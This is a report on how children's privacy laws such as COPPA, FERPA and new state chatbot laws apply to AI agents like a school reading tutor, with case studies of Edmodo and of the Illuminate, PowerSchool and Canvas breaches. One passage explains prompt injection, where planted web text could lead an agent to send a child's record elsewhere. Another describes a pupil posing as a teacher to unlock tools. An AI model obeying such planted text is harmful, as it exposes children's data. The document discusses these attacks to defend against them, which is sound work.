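# Keeping AI agents compliant with children's data protection rules

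## Children's data law and how AI agents handle data

Children's data protection law governs what companies, schools and public bodies may do with children's personal information. In the United States, the main law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which covers children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, applies the Act through a regulation called the COPPA Rule. A separate federal law covers school records, and many states have added their own laws. Europe relies on general data protection law with special provisions for children.

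Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for websites and apps, where a designer decides in advance which boxes a child fills in. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, can take actions through tools and may keep memory. Nobody decides in advance what a child will tell it or what it will pass on. Suppose a school district gives a ten-year-old pupil an AI agent as a reading tutor. The tutor can look up her record in the district's database, message her teacher, search the web and keep notes between sessions. The district buys the tutor from a vendor, which rents the underlying model from another company, the model provider.

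### The duties in the COPPA Rule

The FTC published its latest amendments to the Rule in April 2025 as *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), after a round of public comment that began in January 2024. Jones Day's *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule* describes them as the first major update since 2013. The amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, has the current text under *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*.

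COPPA's duties fall on the operator, the company responsible for an online service that collects children's data. A company must comply if its service targets children, which the FTC judges from factors such as subject matter, animated characters, advertising and evidence about the audience. A company with a general-audience service must comply only if it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's data, the test at issue in the TikTok and Sendit cases. The Rule covers only commercial services, so in the example the operator is the vendor, not the school district.

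The definition of personal information includes a child's name, address and telephone number, recordings of her voice, voiceprints, and persistent identifiers such as a device's serial number. The category that matters most for an agent is anything about the child or her parents that the operator collects online from her and combines with another identifier in the definition. Since the tutor's pupil is logged in, nearly everything she tells it qualifies. Collection also includes "prompting, or encouraging a child to submit personal information online", so a tutor that opens with a question about her weekend is already collecting personal information.

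An operator then has seven duties:

- Notice: the operator must tell the parent directly what it intends to collect, how it will use the information, and the identities or "specific categories" of any third parties that will receive it. It must also post a notice online that names every operator collecting data through the service.
- Verifiable parental consent: the operator must have the parent's permission "before any collection, use, or disclosure of personal information from children", and must get it again if its practices change materially.
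- Separate consent for disclosure: the parent must be able to accept collection and use while refusing disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is "integral to the website or online service". The Apitor and Disney cases bear on that exception.
- Limits on collection: the operator may not make a game, a prize or another activity depend on the child's "disclosing more personal information than is reasonably necessary".
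- Security: the operator must keep a written security program, put at least one employee in charge of it, assess risks at least once a year, and regularly test its safeguards. Before it lets another company handle the data, it must check that the company can protect it and get written assurances.
- Retention: the operator may keep the data only as long as is "reasonably necessary to fulfill the specific purpose(s)" of collection, and never indefinitely. A written policy must give the purposes, the business need and a timeframe for deletion.
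- Parental access and deletion: on request, the operator must let a parent review what it has collected, refuse further use, and have the data deleted. It must first make sure that the person asking is the parent.

Verifiable parental consent means permission obtained by a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person agreeing is the child's parent. A parent can sign and return a form, pay with a card that notifies the account holder, speak to trained staff by phone or video, answer questions too hard for a 12-year-old, or show government identification. An operator can also confirm consent by email or text message, but only if it does not disclose the child's data.

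Whether a tutor's vendor discloses data depends on what the companies that receive the data do with it. A company that uses the data only to support the service's "internal operations" is not a third party, and passing data to it is not a disclosure. The Rule lists seven such activities, including maintaining the service, keeping it secure and personalizing its content. A model provider that only uses the pupil's words to return an answer can reasonably claim to qualify. A provider that also trains its models on her words does not qualify, and the lawsuits against OpenAI concern this kind of training. Neither does a search company that uses her queries for its own purposes. A vendor that relies on email confirmation could therefore lose the right to use it because of one web search containing her name.

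The duty to renew consent is also awkward for agents because developers can add tools to an agent far more easily than they can add features to a conventional app. If the vendor gives the tutor web search in the middle of the school year, the child sees the same screen, but her words can now reach a new company. That looks like a material change, which would require the vendor to give new notice and get new consent.

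The Rule has nine narrow exceptions to prior parental consent. One lets an operator record a child's voice to answer the child's specific request, provided it collects nothing else, discloses nothing and deletes the recording immediately afterwards. An AI tutor that keeps notes on how a child reads aloud does not qualify for this exception. None of the nine mentions schools. FTC guidance is the basis for school authorization, in which a school agrees in place of a parent to the collection of pupils' data for educational use only. The Edmodo case concerned the limits of this practice.

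### Other laws that reach the same pupil

COPPA's duties apply to information collected from a child. The tutor gets the pupil's record from the district, so other laws provide most of its protection. The laws differ in whom they bind and whom they protect.

| Law | Who must comply | Who is protected |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA Rule (US) | Operators of commercial services directed to children, or with actual knowledge of a child user | Children under 13 |
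| FERPA (US) | Schools and education agencies that receive federal education funds | Pupils and students of any age |
| Education Law 2-d (New York) | School districts, schools, the state education department and their contractors | Pupils, and some staff |
| Pupil privacy law as amended by AB 1159 (California) | Operators of services that schools use and that the company designed or marketed for schools | Pupils from kindergarten to grade 12 |
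| SB 1119 (California) | Companies that offer companion chatbots | Children under 18 |
| AI companion law (New York) | Companies that offer conversational generative AI, with some exemptions | Children under 18 |
| GDPR (EU) and UK GDPR | Controllers and processors | Everyone, with added rules for children |
| Children's Code (UK) | Online services that children are likely to use | Children under 18 |

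The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) gives parents the right to see their child's education records and ask for corrections. A school generally needs a parent's written consent to release identifiable information from those records. An exception allows it to share them with a software contractor without that consent, by treating the contractor as a "school official". The contractor must do work the school's own staff would otherwise do, handle the records under the school's direct control, and use them only for that work. The tutor's access to the pupil's record would normally rest on this exception. As a last resort, the government can withhold federal money from a school that violates the Act, but parents cannot sue under it.

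New York's Education Law 2-d bars contractors from selling pupils' data or using it for marketing and requires them to encrypt it. Each contract must state where the contractor will store the data, how it will hold its subcontractors to the same terms, and what will happen to the data when the contract ends.

California passed its student privacy law in 2014, and more than twenty states followed, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an advocacy group. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a revision, Assembly Bill 1159, on 10 September 2026. The stricter rules start in 2027, according to Echelman's *Tech companies are selling kids’ data* (2026). The enacted text, reproduced on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy as *AB 1159* (2026), covers information that school staff supply, which COPPA largely misses, as well as what the pupil types. An operator may share the data with a service provider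 only under a contract that limits the provider to the contracted service, forbids it to pass the data on, and requires reasonable security. The operator must delete a pupil's data when the school asks, and may not keep a record beyond the school's own retention period for it.

AB 1159 also bars operators from using pupils' information to train generative AI or develop any AI system. Later clauses still let operators use information for "maintaining, developing, supporting, improving, or diagnosing" their service and for adaptive learning. When a vendor's whole service is an AI system, developing the service is hard to distinguish from developing an AI system, and the law leaves regulators and courts to draw that line. The law also prohibits operators from knowingly collecting or keeping information about a pupil's immigration status, sexual health, sexual orientation or gender identity.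 A conventional app can comply by not asking for this information on its forms, but a vendor whose tutor holds open conversations needs some way to notice when a child volunteers it and to discard it.

Newsom also signed Senate Bill 1119 that day. It is one of 13 bills on children's online safety that Lecher (2026) describes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, and most of its data rules start on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the operator of a companion chatbot must switch off "persistent conversational memory" for users under 18, and only a parent can switch it on. The operator may not sell a child's data, and may use or share it only as needed to provide what the child requested, protect safety or comply with the law. The definition of memory excludes information needed to "enable user preferences,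 including, but not limited to, educational settings". A vendor could argue that this exclusion covers a tutor's notes on a child's reading level, but it would be much harder to argue that it covers notes on the child's family.

SB 1119 can also require an operator to keep data. If a conversation indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, and the operator has had to alert a parent, the operator must keep the record for at least three years and may not delete the account during that time. Meanwhile, a parent of a child under 13 might order deletion under COPPA. SB 1119 does not require an operator to break federal law, so the federal duty would probably prevail, though an operator would want legal advice before acting on that.

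The reading tutor may not be a companion chatbot. California's existing definition, summarized in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)*, depends partly on whether a system can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, and it has several exemptions. A tutor that drills spelling seems unlikely to qualify, though it would be more likely to if it remembered the pupil's worries and raised them the next day. SB 1119 exempts universities and colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use, but has no matching exemption for schools.

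New York's definition is wider, covering any generative AI with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" (New York State Senate, 2026, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a lobbying memo against an earlier version, the Business Council of New York State objected that the bill would cover tutoring tools used in schools. The final text exempts some systems for customer service, research or technical assistance, but only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A tutor that can search the web would have trouble meeting that condition.

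Among other features, the New York law prohibits systems from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that they acquired from the minor more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. Parents cannot waive this prohibition. An operator that wants to offer such features to adults must first check users' ages, use the age data only for that check, and delete it immediately afterward. A court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, and can impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

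LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, quotes Hochul at the signing: "No longer will chatbots be allowed to keep sensitive information" about a minor's health. The bill text is narrower. It prohibits a system from using such information later but does not prohibit a company from storing it. A vendor could keep a year of transcripts in its logs and comply with this clause, provided the tutor never used them. COPPA's retention duty would still apply to the logs for a child under 13.

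In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all personal data. It divides responsibility between the controller, which decides why and how data is used, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. Another company that the processor uses, such as a model provider, is a subprocessor. Under Article 8, a company that relies on consent to offer an online service directly to a child under 16 needs a parent's agreement, though a country may lower that age to as little as 13, as the United Kingdom has. Schools often rely on a public task instead of consent as their legal basis, in which case Article 8 does not apply. The UK data protection regulator's Children's Code, issued in 2020, has 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use, including high privacy settings by default and collecting no more data than the service needs.

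### How an agent handles data

A language model takes in text and produces text, and by itself it retains nothing between calls. The software around it makes the exchange seem continuous by assembling a new text, called the context, for each call. The context starts with the developer's instructions, which cover what the agent is for, which tools it has and what it must not do. The conversation so far comes next, along with whatever the tools have returned. If the model provider runs the model on its own computers, the provider receives the whole context with every call.

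A tool call is a request an agent sends to other software, such as a database, a search engine or an email service. The model writes the name of a tool and the details of the request, for example a pupil number for the records database. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again. Suppose the tutor takes twenty model calls to finish a session and retrieves the pupil's record after the second. The software then sends the record to the provider with each of the remaining eighteen calls, whether or not the call requires it.

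Memory is anything an agent stores about a user between sessions. It may be a short list of facts, a summary of each session or a searchable archive of past conversations. The software keeps it in a database outside the model and copies some of it into the context when the next session begins. The model often selects what to store, so the vendor may not know in advance what its database will hold about a child.

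Companies keep logs of what the agent did. Developers need these logs to find faults, and security staff need them to investigate incidents. A full log contains everything that entered the context, including the child's record. The vendor keeps logs, and the search and email services may keep their own. The model provider may also keep prompts for a time to detect abuse, unless the vendor has negotiated zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts or outputs after answering.

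Developers can limit an agent in two ways, and the difference recurs in the cases. They can write an instruction, such as "do not mention the pupil's medical needs to anyone but her teacher", which the model will usually follow but can disregard. Or they can build the limit into the software, for instance with a records tool that returns only the pupil's reading level, so the model never receives her medical record and cannot leak it.

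### One session with the reading tutor

The table follows the pupil through a single session and marks each point where someone collects her data, stores it or sends it out.

| Moment | Data involved | What happens to it | Duty most at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| She logs in | Name, pupil number, device identifier | Vendor collects and stores it | Notice and consent |
| She reads a page aloud | Recording of her voice, then a transcript | Vendor collects it; sends it out if another company does the speech recognition | Consent, retention |
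| Tutor looks up her record | Reading level, and perhaps attendance and special-education plan | District sends it to the vendor, and the vendor to the model provider | FERPA's school-official conditions, state law |
| She explains that she has not practised because her mother is in hospital | A fact about her parent | Vendor collects it; sends it to the model provider | Notice and consent |
| Tutor searches the web for a story about horses | The search words, and any detail the model adds | Vendor sends it to a search company | Separate consent for disclosure |
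| Tutor messages her teacher | Summary of the session | Vendor sends it through an email service; school stores it | Security, FERPA |
| Tutor writes a note for next time | Trouble with silent letters; mother in hospital | Vendor stores it in memory | Retention, New York's twelve-hour limit |
| Session ends | Everything above | Vendor, and perhaps the provider, stores it in logs | Retention, deletion |

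The vendor and the district can prevent the most harm at the record lookup, since the tutor needs only a reading level and the database holds far more. The web search carries two risks. The model may write a query such as "easy horse stories for a ten-year-old with dyslexia at Lincoln School", which gives a search company enough to narrow down who she is. The results may also contain text from strangers, including prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads that the agent then obeys as if it were an instruction. If the agent has just read a child's record and can also send messages, such text could make it send that record to someone else.

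Deletion is harder than it appears in the table. If the pupil's mother asks the vendor to delete what her daughter said about her, the remark may exist in the voice recording, the vendor's transcript, the logs of the vendor and the model provider, the tutor's note and the message to the teacher. COPPA defines deletion as removing information so that it "cannot be retrieved in the normal course of business", so erasing only the note is not enough if an engineer can still retrieve the transcript. The copy in the teacher's mailbox belongs to the school, so the mother would have to ask the school to delete it.

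## Edmodo: consent obtained through schools

A mother who asks the tutor's vendor to delete her daughter's remarks may never have agreed to her daughter using the tutor, because many school districts buy online services and consent on parents' behalf. The FTC permits this school authorization within limits, which it enforced in a 2023 case against Edmodo, a California company that ran online classrooms.

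Teachers used Edmodo to post assignments, set quizzes and message pupils and parents. Schools and districts could buy a subscription version, and any teacher could open a free account without the school's approval. The *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), which the U.S. Department of Justice filed on the FTC's behalf, alleged that Edmodo collected pupils' names and email addresses, and sometimes their phone numbers and birthdates. It also alleged that Edmodo recorded device details and internet addresses. From at least 2018 until September 2022, according to the complaint, Edmodo used those identifiers to show ads to pupils on the free version and let its advertising partners collect pupils' internet addresses.

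Edmodo estimated that about 600,000 American children under 13 used the service in 2020. It kept pupils' data indefinitely until March 2020, when it adopted its first deletion policy. By then it had about 36 million student accounts, of which only one million were active that year. Under the new policy, it deleted accounts after two years without use. The government objected to that as well, because Edmodo had never shown why it needed the data for two more years.

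Edmodo closed its American service in about September 2022, while the FTC was investigating it. It settled in May 2023 without admitting or denying the allegations, so no judge ruled on the government's reasoning, though much of that reasoning follows guidance the FTC had already published. Harris Freier, a privacy lawyer quoted in THE Journal's *FTC Suit Against Edmodo is a Warning Shot for Ed Tech* (2023), considered Edmodo "more extreme" than most education companies but thought some of its practices were not uncommon.

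### When a school can stand in for a parent

When the FTC first issued the COPPA Rule in 1999, it explained that schools could help with parental consent in two ways. A school can consent as the parents' agent, or it can act as an intermediary, passing the company's notice to parents and collecting their answers. Edmodo claimed to have relied on schools in both roles, but the government argued that the company had not met the conditions for either.

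A school must know what it is agreeing to before it can consent as the parents' agent, so the operator must give the school the same type of direct notice it would give a parent. The only notice on Edmodo's sign-up screen for teachers was a line of small print linking to its terms of service and privacy policy, and a teacher could register without opening either. Both documents mixed data practices with unrelated matters such as intellectual property, although the Rule forbids unrelated material in a direct notice. Subscribing schools got no proper notice either. Their contract only had them state that they had "the authority and consent (if required)" to share pupils' data.

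Better notice would not have made Edmodo's advertising compliant. A school can consent for parents because of its role in educating their children, so its authority covers only educational uses. The FTC's staff guidance allows a school to consent to data collection for the school's use and benefit "and for no other commercial purpose". Edmodo's advertisements earned money for Edmodo, so only parents could have consented to them.

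The advertisements were contextual, so Edmodo matched them to the page instead of to a profile of the child. The COPPA Rule treats contextual advertising as one of a service's internal operations, so a company that collects only a device identifier can show such advertisements without asking any parent. Edmodo also held names and email addresses, so it needed consent, and the government argued that a school could not give it for a service that used pupils' data for advertising. A use can therefore count as an internal operation under the Rule and still exceed what a school can authorize, and a tutor's vendor has to pass both tests.

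Edmodo did not properly tell schools that they were acting as its intermediaries in obtaining parental consent. In a paragraph at the bottom of the second page of its terms of service, it said schools and teachers were "solely responsible for complying with COPPA" and told them to get written consent from every parent. It promised links to a sample permission slip and further information, but neither link existed. It never checked whether schools had obtained consent. Some schools wrongly told parents that Edmodo carried no advertisements.

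### Why the government called the practice unfair

The government also charged Edmodo with an unfair practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that teachers had spent time trying to comply with a law Edmodo had explained badly, and that children had lost that teaching time and control of their data. It also argued that schools could not avoid the harm because Edmodo had withheld the facts they needed, and that shifting compliance work to them benefited only Edmodo. According to the FTC, this was its first unfairness charge over a company's dealings with schools.

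The claim about lost time is weaker than the claim about children's data. The government did not estimate how much time teachers lost, and a teacher who never found Edmodo's clause would have lost none by reading it. The claim about children's data largely repeats the COPPA charge, but the unfairness charge adds a separate basis for liability when a company hands its legal duty to schools without adequate information or support. Edmodo's clause could not have been accurate, because the COPPA duties include data security and retention limits, which a teacher cannot carry out on a company's servers.

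Under COPPA, the operator remains answerable to the FTC whatever its contract provides. Contracts can still divide the work, as the 2026 Microsoft agreement with the teachers' unions does by assigning the consent duty. European law divides responsibility between schools and companies differently.

### What the order required

The parties set out the terms in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), and the U.S. District Court, Northern District of California, in *United States v. Edmodo, LLC* (2023), entered the order on 27 June 2023. It set a civil penalty of $6 million but suspended it because Edmodo could not pay. The full sum falls due if Edmodo misstated its finances. The order binds Edmodo if it returns to the American market, and its main duties are these:

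- Edmodo may rely on a school's authorization only under a written agreement. The agreement must limit the data to educational purposes and describe everything Edmodo collects, uses and discloses. A school employee must give a name and title and confirm having the authority to consent.
- The agreement must put the data under the school's direct control, so that the school can review it, stop its use and have it deleted.
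- Edmodo may not use schools as intermediaries to obtain parents' consent.
- Edmodo must give notice and get consent again, from the parent or the school, before any material change in its practices.
- Edmodo may not collect more data than a child needs to provide to take part in an activity. The government had not charged it with breaking that part of the Rule.
- Edmodo must publish a retention schedule and delete pupils' data within a year after a school's agreement ends, unless the school asks for a different period.
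- Edmodo had 60 days to destroy existing data from accounts without valid consent, and 90 days to destroy any models built from data collected without it.

The order defines an educational purpose as any use related to a child's education, including administration. It excludes commercial purposes unrelated to the service the school requested, such as "advertising or building user profiles". An AI tutor's memory is a profile of the pupil in the ordinary sense, but notes on her trouble with silent letters have an educational purpose because they serve the tutoring the district asked for. If the vendor used the same notes to decide which families might buy a summer course, it would need parental consent.

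### What the 2025 amendments left open

In January 2024 the FTC proposed adding school authorization to the COPPA Rule as a formal exception to parental consent. According to the FTC's supporting statement, *COPPA NPRM* (2024), a vendor relying on the exception would have had to post an online notice, notify the school directly and sign a written agreement with it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explained in its analysis *Still growing up* that the agreement would have named the person giving consent and confirmed that the school had authorized that person.

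Under the proposal, vendors could have used pupils' data to improve and develop products but not for general marketing, according to Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Proposes Rule Changes to Address Children's Online Privacy*. The marketing ban would have extended to educational services, according to *FTC Issues Proposed Rule on COPPA* by AASA, the school superintendents' association.

The FTC left all of this out of the amendments it published in April 2025. The Department of Education was planning to revise its FERPA regulations, and the FTC did not want to adopt rules that might conflict with them. It said it would keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance. *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts* called the FTC's reason "a flimsy excuse" and objected that the decision left schools and parents still uncertain. But the FTC's concern had some basis, since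 the Future of Privacy Forum's comments on the proposal had pointed to several places where the school exception needed clearer alignment with FERPA.

School authorization therefore remains only as guidance. The Rule still does not define an educational purpose, and Edmodo's written-agreement terms bind only Edmodo. IAPP's *A view from DC* listed the loss of uniform contract duties, which would have given schools control of the data, among the drawbacks of the FTC's retreat.

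The rest of the amended Rule, including the new duties on retention and security, applies to vendors that rely on schools. Since a school should get the same type of notice as a parent, the vendor should now tell the school which third parties, or which categories of third parties, will receive pupils' data. The FTC did not settle whether a school can give the new separate consent to such disclosure. A school probably cannot do so if the recipient will use the data for its own commercial purposes, because that takes the data outside the educational context.

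### What the district authorized when the tutor changes

Suppose the district signed an agreement for the reading tutor in August, and the vendor adds web search in January. The August agreement does not cover search, because the vendor had not described it to the district. The vendor should send the district a new notice and wait for an answer before any pupil's words reach the search company. It should not treat silence as agreement; Edmodo had to destroy the data of accounts that refused or never responded.

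Asking the district in August to agree to "any tools we may add" would not work, because the notice must cover the recipients of the data, and a vendor cannot describe recipients it has not yet chosen. The vendor could describe a planned search tool in August, including the search company and the data involved, and release it later.

An agent's data practices can also change without anyone adding a tool. A vendor may install a newer model that collects more data by asking pupils more about their lives. A company whose tool the agent already uses may start storing the requests it receives. Neither change would appear in a list of new features, so the vendor would need to test what each version asks children and what it sends out, then compare the results with the notice the district received.

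The table applies the Edmodo reasoning to several changes. Its answers are inferences, partly because neither the Rule nor the order defines a "material" change.

| Change to the tutor | Does the August authorization cover it? |
|---|---|
| A teacher assigns harder books | Yes, since the data and its uses stay the same |
| The vendor installs a newer model on the same contract terms | Probably, unless the model draws more personal information from pupils |
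| The vendor adds web search | No, so the district must authorize it first |
| The vendor studies transcripts to fix the tutor's errors | Probably, if the August notice described this use |
| The vendor uses transcripts to build a separate product for sale | No, and the vendor would need parents' consent |

When a teacher switches on a feature in a settings menu, the click does not prove that the teacher has authority to consent for the school. FTC staff recommend that the school or district, rather than individual teachers, decide which services are acceptable, though a district can delegate that decision to a teacher. Edmodo's terms had each teacher declare that the school had given permission, but this did not protect the company. The order against Edmodo now requires a named employee who has the authority to consent for the school.

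FTC staff also expect a vendor to make sure that the person consenting is not a child pretending to be a teacher. This is a particular risk for an agent that takes instructions in conversation, since a pupil can type that she is the teacher and ask for web search. The vendor can prevent this by managing permissions outside the conversation, in the software around the model. That software would hold a list of the tools each district has authorized, block calls to any other tool, and let only the district's administrator change the list. Teachers could turn the authorized tools on and off, which would be a decision about teaching and would need no new consent.

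### Whether schools should be the ones to inform parents

Edmodo's approach has a reasonable argument behind it, since a school knows who each child's parents are and already writes to them. A vendor would often have to ask a ten-year-old for her mother's email address, then persuade the mother to open a message from a company she has never heard of. Individual consent also takes schools time, and IAPP described the 2024 proposal as an attempt to avoid overburdening districts with a parental consent request for every product. PIPC argued that parents would have to evaluate complicated risks themselves if schools no longer consented for them.

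These are good reasons for the school to deliver the notice, but the school needs the vendor's help to write it, because only the vendor knows which companies receive a pupil's words and how long it keeps its logs. Some schools wrongly told parents that Edmodo had no advertisements. The government did not count these schools, so the case is weak evidence of how well schools inform parents in general. It does show what can happen when a vendor leaves schools to work out its practices for themselves.

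Under the order, Edmodo must still give each school a link to its online notice and recommend that the school post it on its website. The ban on using schools as intermediaries goes further than the government's legal argument, because the government faulted Edmodo for failing to instruct and check on schools but did not object to the intermediary role itself. Another vendor could ask a district to forward a notice and collect parents' answers, if the vendor wrote the notice and confirmed that parents had replied.

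When a school consents as the parents' agent, however, parents may not be told. The FTC's staff guidance lets the vendor presume that the school has obtained parents' consent, but only recommends, as a best practice, that the school tell parents which services it has approved. A district could therefore authorize the reading tutor, and later its web search, without the pupil's mother receiving notice of either under COPPA. To prevent that, the district would need its own rule that parents receive each notice the vendor sends.

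## Illuminate, PowerSchool and Canvas: breaches of student records

A mother who receives every notice about the reading tutor still has to rely on its vendor to protect her daughter's records from thieves. Three large breaches of school software since 2021 show how vendors have failed to protect such records. The breach at Illuminate Education is the best documented, because the FTC and three states investigated it and published their allegations or findings.

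Illuminate sells schools software for taking attendance, running tests, screening for learning disabilities and tracking behavior. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, its databases held pupils' names, birthdates, race, disabilities and disciplinary incidents, and recorded whether a child was homeless or in foster care. Some California entries included a code for a traumatic brain injury, according to the state's complaint.

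### How the attackers got in

Illuminate kept this data on computers it rented from Amazon. Staff and software could log in with access keys, which are pairs of codes used instead of a password. On 27 and 28 December 2021, attackers tried five stolen keys, according to the findings in the New York Attorney General's settlement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*. The fifth key worked. It had administrator rights and belonged to a former employee. The key was about ten years old, and nobody had disabled it after the employee left, which was in April 2018 according to the FTC and in 2017 according to California.

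The attackers used it to create a new account that bypassed the second login check. They reset database passwords and copied 787 backups containing the records of more than 10.1 million students. Illuminate had stored the data in plain text. It also kept the backups in the same part of its network as the live databases, so the same key gave access to both.

An Amazon monitoring tool flagged 44 unusual events between 27 December and 2 January. The tool could not send alerts by itself, and nobody at Illuminate read its findings. The company noticed the intrusion only on 8 January, when the attackers began deleting files and several of its websites went down. Illuminate later paid an undisclosed sum to get the data back. The attackers did not return all of it, and Illuminate cannot confirm that they destroyed their copies.

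Illuminate never found out how the attackers obtained the keys. Its developers had at times written three of the five keys into its source code, and an online archive kept old versions of that code after the developers removed two of the keys from the current version. The attackers may have found keys in the archive, but Illuminate found no evidence of a break-in there.

### The warning and the promises

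In January 2020 a security firm gave Illuminate a grade of C and reported weak control over accounts and passwords. In February 2021 the same firm found that Illuminate still had not fixed those problems. According to New York's findings, the firm was assessing Illuminate's internal, non-cloud systems, which makes the warning described by the FTC less directly relevant to the breach, because the attackers came in through the Amazon account. Still, the firm had found many inactive accounts, and a company that took that finding seriously would have looked for old accounts everywhere.

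Illuminate stated in its privacy policy, "We protect your data like it's our own." Its contracts with New York districts specifically required it to encrypt pupils' data, close departing employees' accounts automatically, keep keys out of source code, give each account the least access it needed, and return or destroy data when a contract ended. According to the state, Illuminate broke every one of these terms. A district that wants similar terms from the tutor's vendor should also ask for evidence that the vendor meets them, such as a current list of accounts and the results of an outside test.

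Illuminate had no policy for deleting data until March 2022. The attackers took records from about 2011 to 2013 that belonged to a former client in New York, and others from an Illinois district that had never used the product. The company had no full inventory of its data, which slowed its warnings to schools. Some contracts required notice within 24 or 48 hours, but Illuminate did not send the first notices until March 2022. In 2023 Illuminate, by then under new owners, found that its first count had missed about 387,000 current and former students.

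### What the settlements required

California, Connecticut and New York announced settlements totaling $5.1 million in November 2025. California received $3.25 million for 3 million affected students, New York $1.7 million for 1.7 million, and Connecticut $150,000 for 28,610, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025). California and New York received about a dollar per student. These were the first enforcement actions under the California and Connecticut student privacy laws, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025). A California judge approved that state's terms, which include five years of outside audits, according to Mealey's *$3.25 Million Settlement, Injunctive Relief Approved In Student Data Breach Case* (2025).

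The FTC proposed its own settlement in December 2025 and made it final on 5 June 2026. It charged Illuminate with unfair security practices and with deception about both its security and how quickly it would report a breach, but not with violating COPPA. Illuminate neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Unlike Edmodo's order, the federal order contains no fine, because the FTC cannot seek civil penalties for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. The order runs for ten years, half the usual term under FTC policy, as the law firm Covington noted on its blog Inside Privacy.

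Public comments changed the order's rules on keeping data. The proposed version, summarized in the FTC's *Illuminate Education, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), let Illuminate keep any data it held "in connection with" its services. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), an advocacy group, objected that the company could interpret this phrase to include advertising or selling data. It asked for a test of reasonable necessity, limits on collection as well as storage, a duty that continues past the first 90 days, and an end to an exception that lets Illuminate's customers override deletion.

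The FTC adopted the necessity test for collecting and processing data. It also required the company's public retention schedule to give a deletion date no later than the purpose or business need requires. It replied to EPIC that the order's provisions together already created a continuing duty.

The FTC kept the exception for customers to allow for schools' day-to-day needs. That is reasonable, since schools have legal duties to keep records. But vendors usually write the standard contract, so a vendor under similar terms could add a clause that "instructs" it to keep everything. A district can prevent this by writing its own deletion dates into the agreement.

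The three sets of terms also regulate who can access pupils' data. The table compares the FTC's *Decision and Order*, New York's settlement and the California Attorney General's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction*.

| Duty | FTC | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| End access that a person no longer needs | Within 30 days | Promptly | Within 24 hours |
| Review who has access | Periodically | At least once a year | At least every quarter |
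| Protect keys | Store no unsecured keys on company systems or in the cloud | Change keys regularly and remove them from code where feasible | Secure administrators' credentials, for example in a vault that changes them |
| Watch for intruders | Establish what normal activity looks like and respond to anything unusual | Alert security staff to suspicious activity | Review logs in real time |

These terms bind only Illuminate, but they show other vendors what regulators now consider reasonable. California's text fits AI agents best because it expressly covers service accounts, the software logins that an agent would normally use to look up records. The access limits in the other two settlements refer to employees, contractors, individuals and organizations, so a vendor could argue that they do not cover an agent's login.

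### PowerSchool and Canvas

PowerSchool, whose software stores enrollment and grade records for school districts, disclosed a breach in January 2025. The attacker had used a stolen login to enter PowerSchool's customer support portal. A maintenance tool there let support staff access the districts' own databases, so the attacker could get records from many districts with one login. The stolen data included names and addresses and, in some districts, Social Security numbers and medical information.

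PowerSchool paid a ransom, but in May 2025 several districts received new extortion demands over the same data. A Massachusetts college student pleaded guilty, and in October 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered about $14 million in restitution. Texas sued PowerSchool in September 2025, alleging that the breach exposed the data of more than 880,000 Texans.

Canvas is a platform that schools and universities use for coursework, grades and messages. Its owner, Instructure, has said that attackers got in on 29 April 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. On 2 May the company described the incident as contained. On 7 May, during final exams, the attackers, a group called ShinyHunters, replaced the Canvas login page at many institutions with a ransom demand. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Instructure told customers both intrusions had exploited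 the same problem with its Free-for-Teacher accounts, which it temporarily shut down.

Instructure confirmed the theft of names, email addresses, student ID numbers, course enrollments and private messages. It found no evidence that the attackers had taken passwords, birthdates or financial information. On 11 May it announced that it had paid for a promise to destroy the data and had received "shred logs" as proof. The law firm Reed Smith warned schools that nobody can enforce such a promise or verify that no copies remain. Congress has opened an inquiry into the breach.

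The largest figures in press coverage of PowerSchool and Canvas come from the attackers, who have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

| | Illuminate | PowerSchool | Canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Former employee's access key | Stolen login to the support portal | Problem with free teacher accounts |
| Scale, from officials or the company | 10.1 million students | More than 880,000 people in Texas | Full scope still under investigation in May 2026 |
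| Scale, from the attackers only | None | About 62 million students and 9.5 million teachers | 275 million people at nearly 9,000 institutions |
| Payment | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; the attacker demanded about $2.85 million | Undisclosed |

### Causes the breaches share

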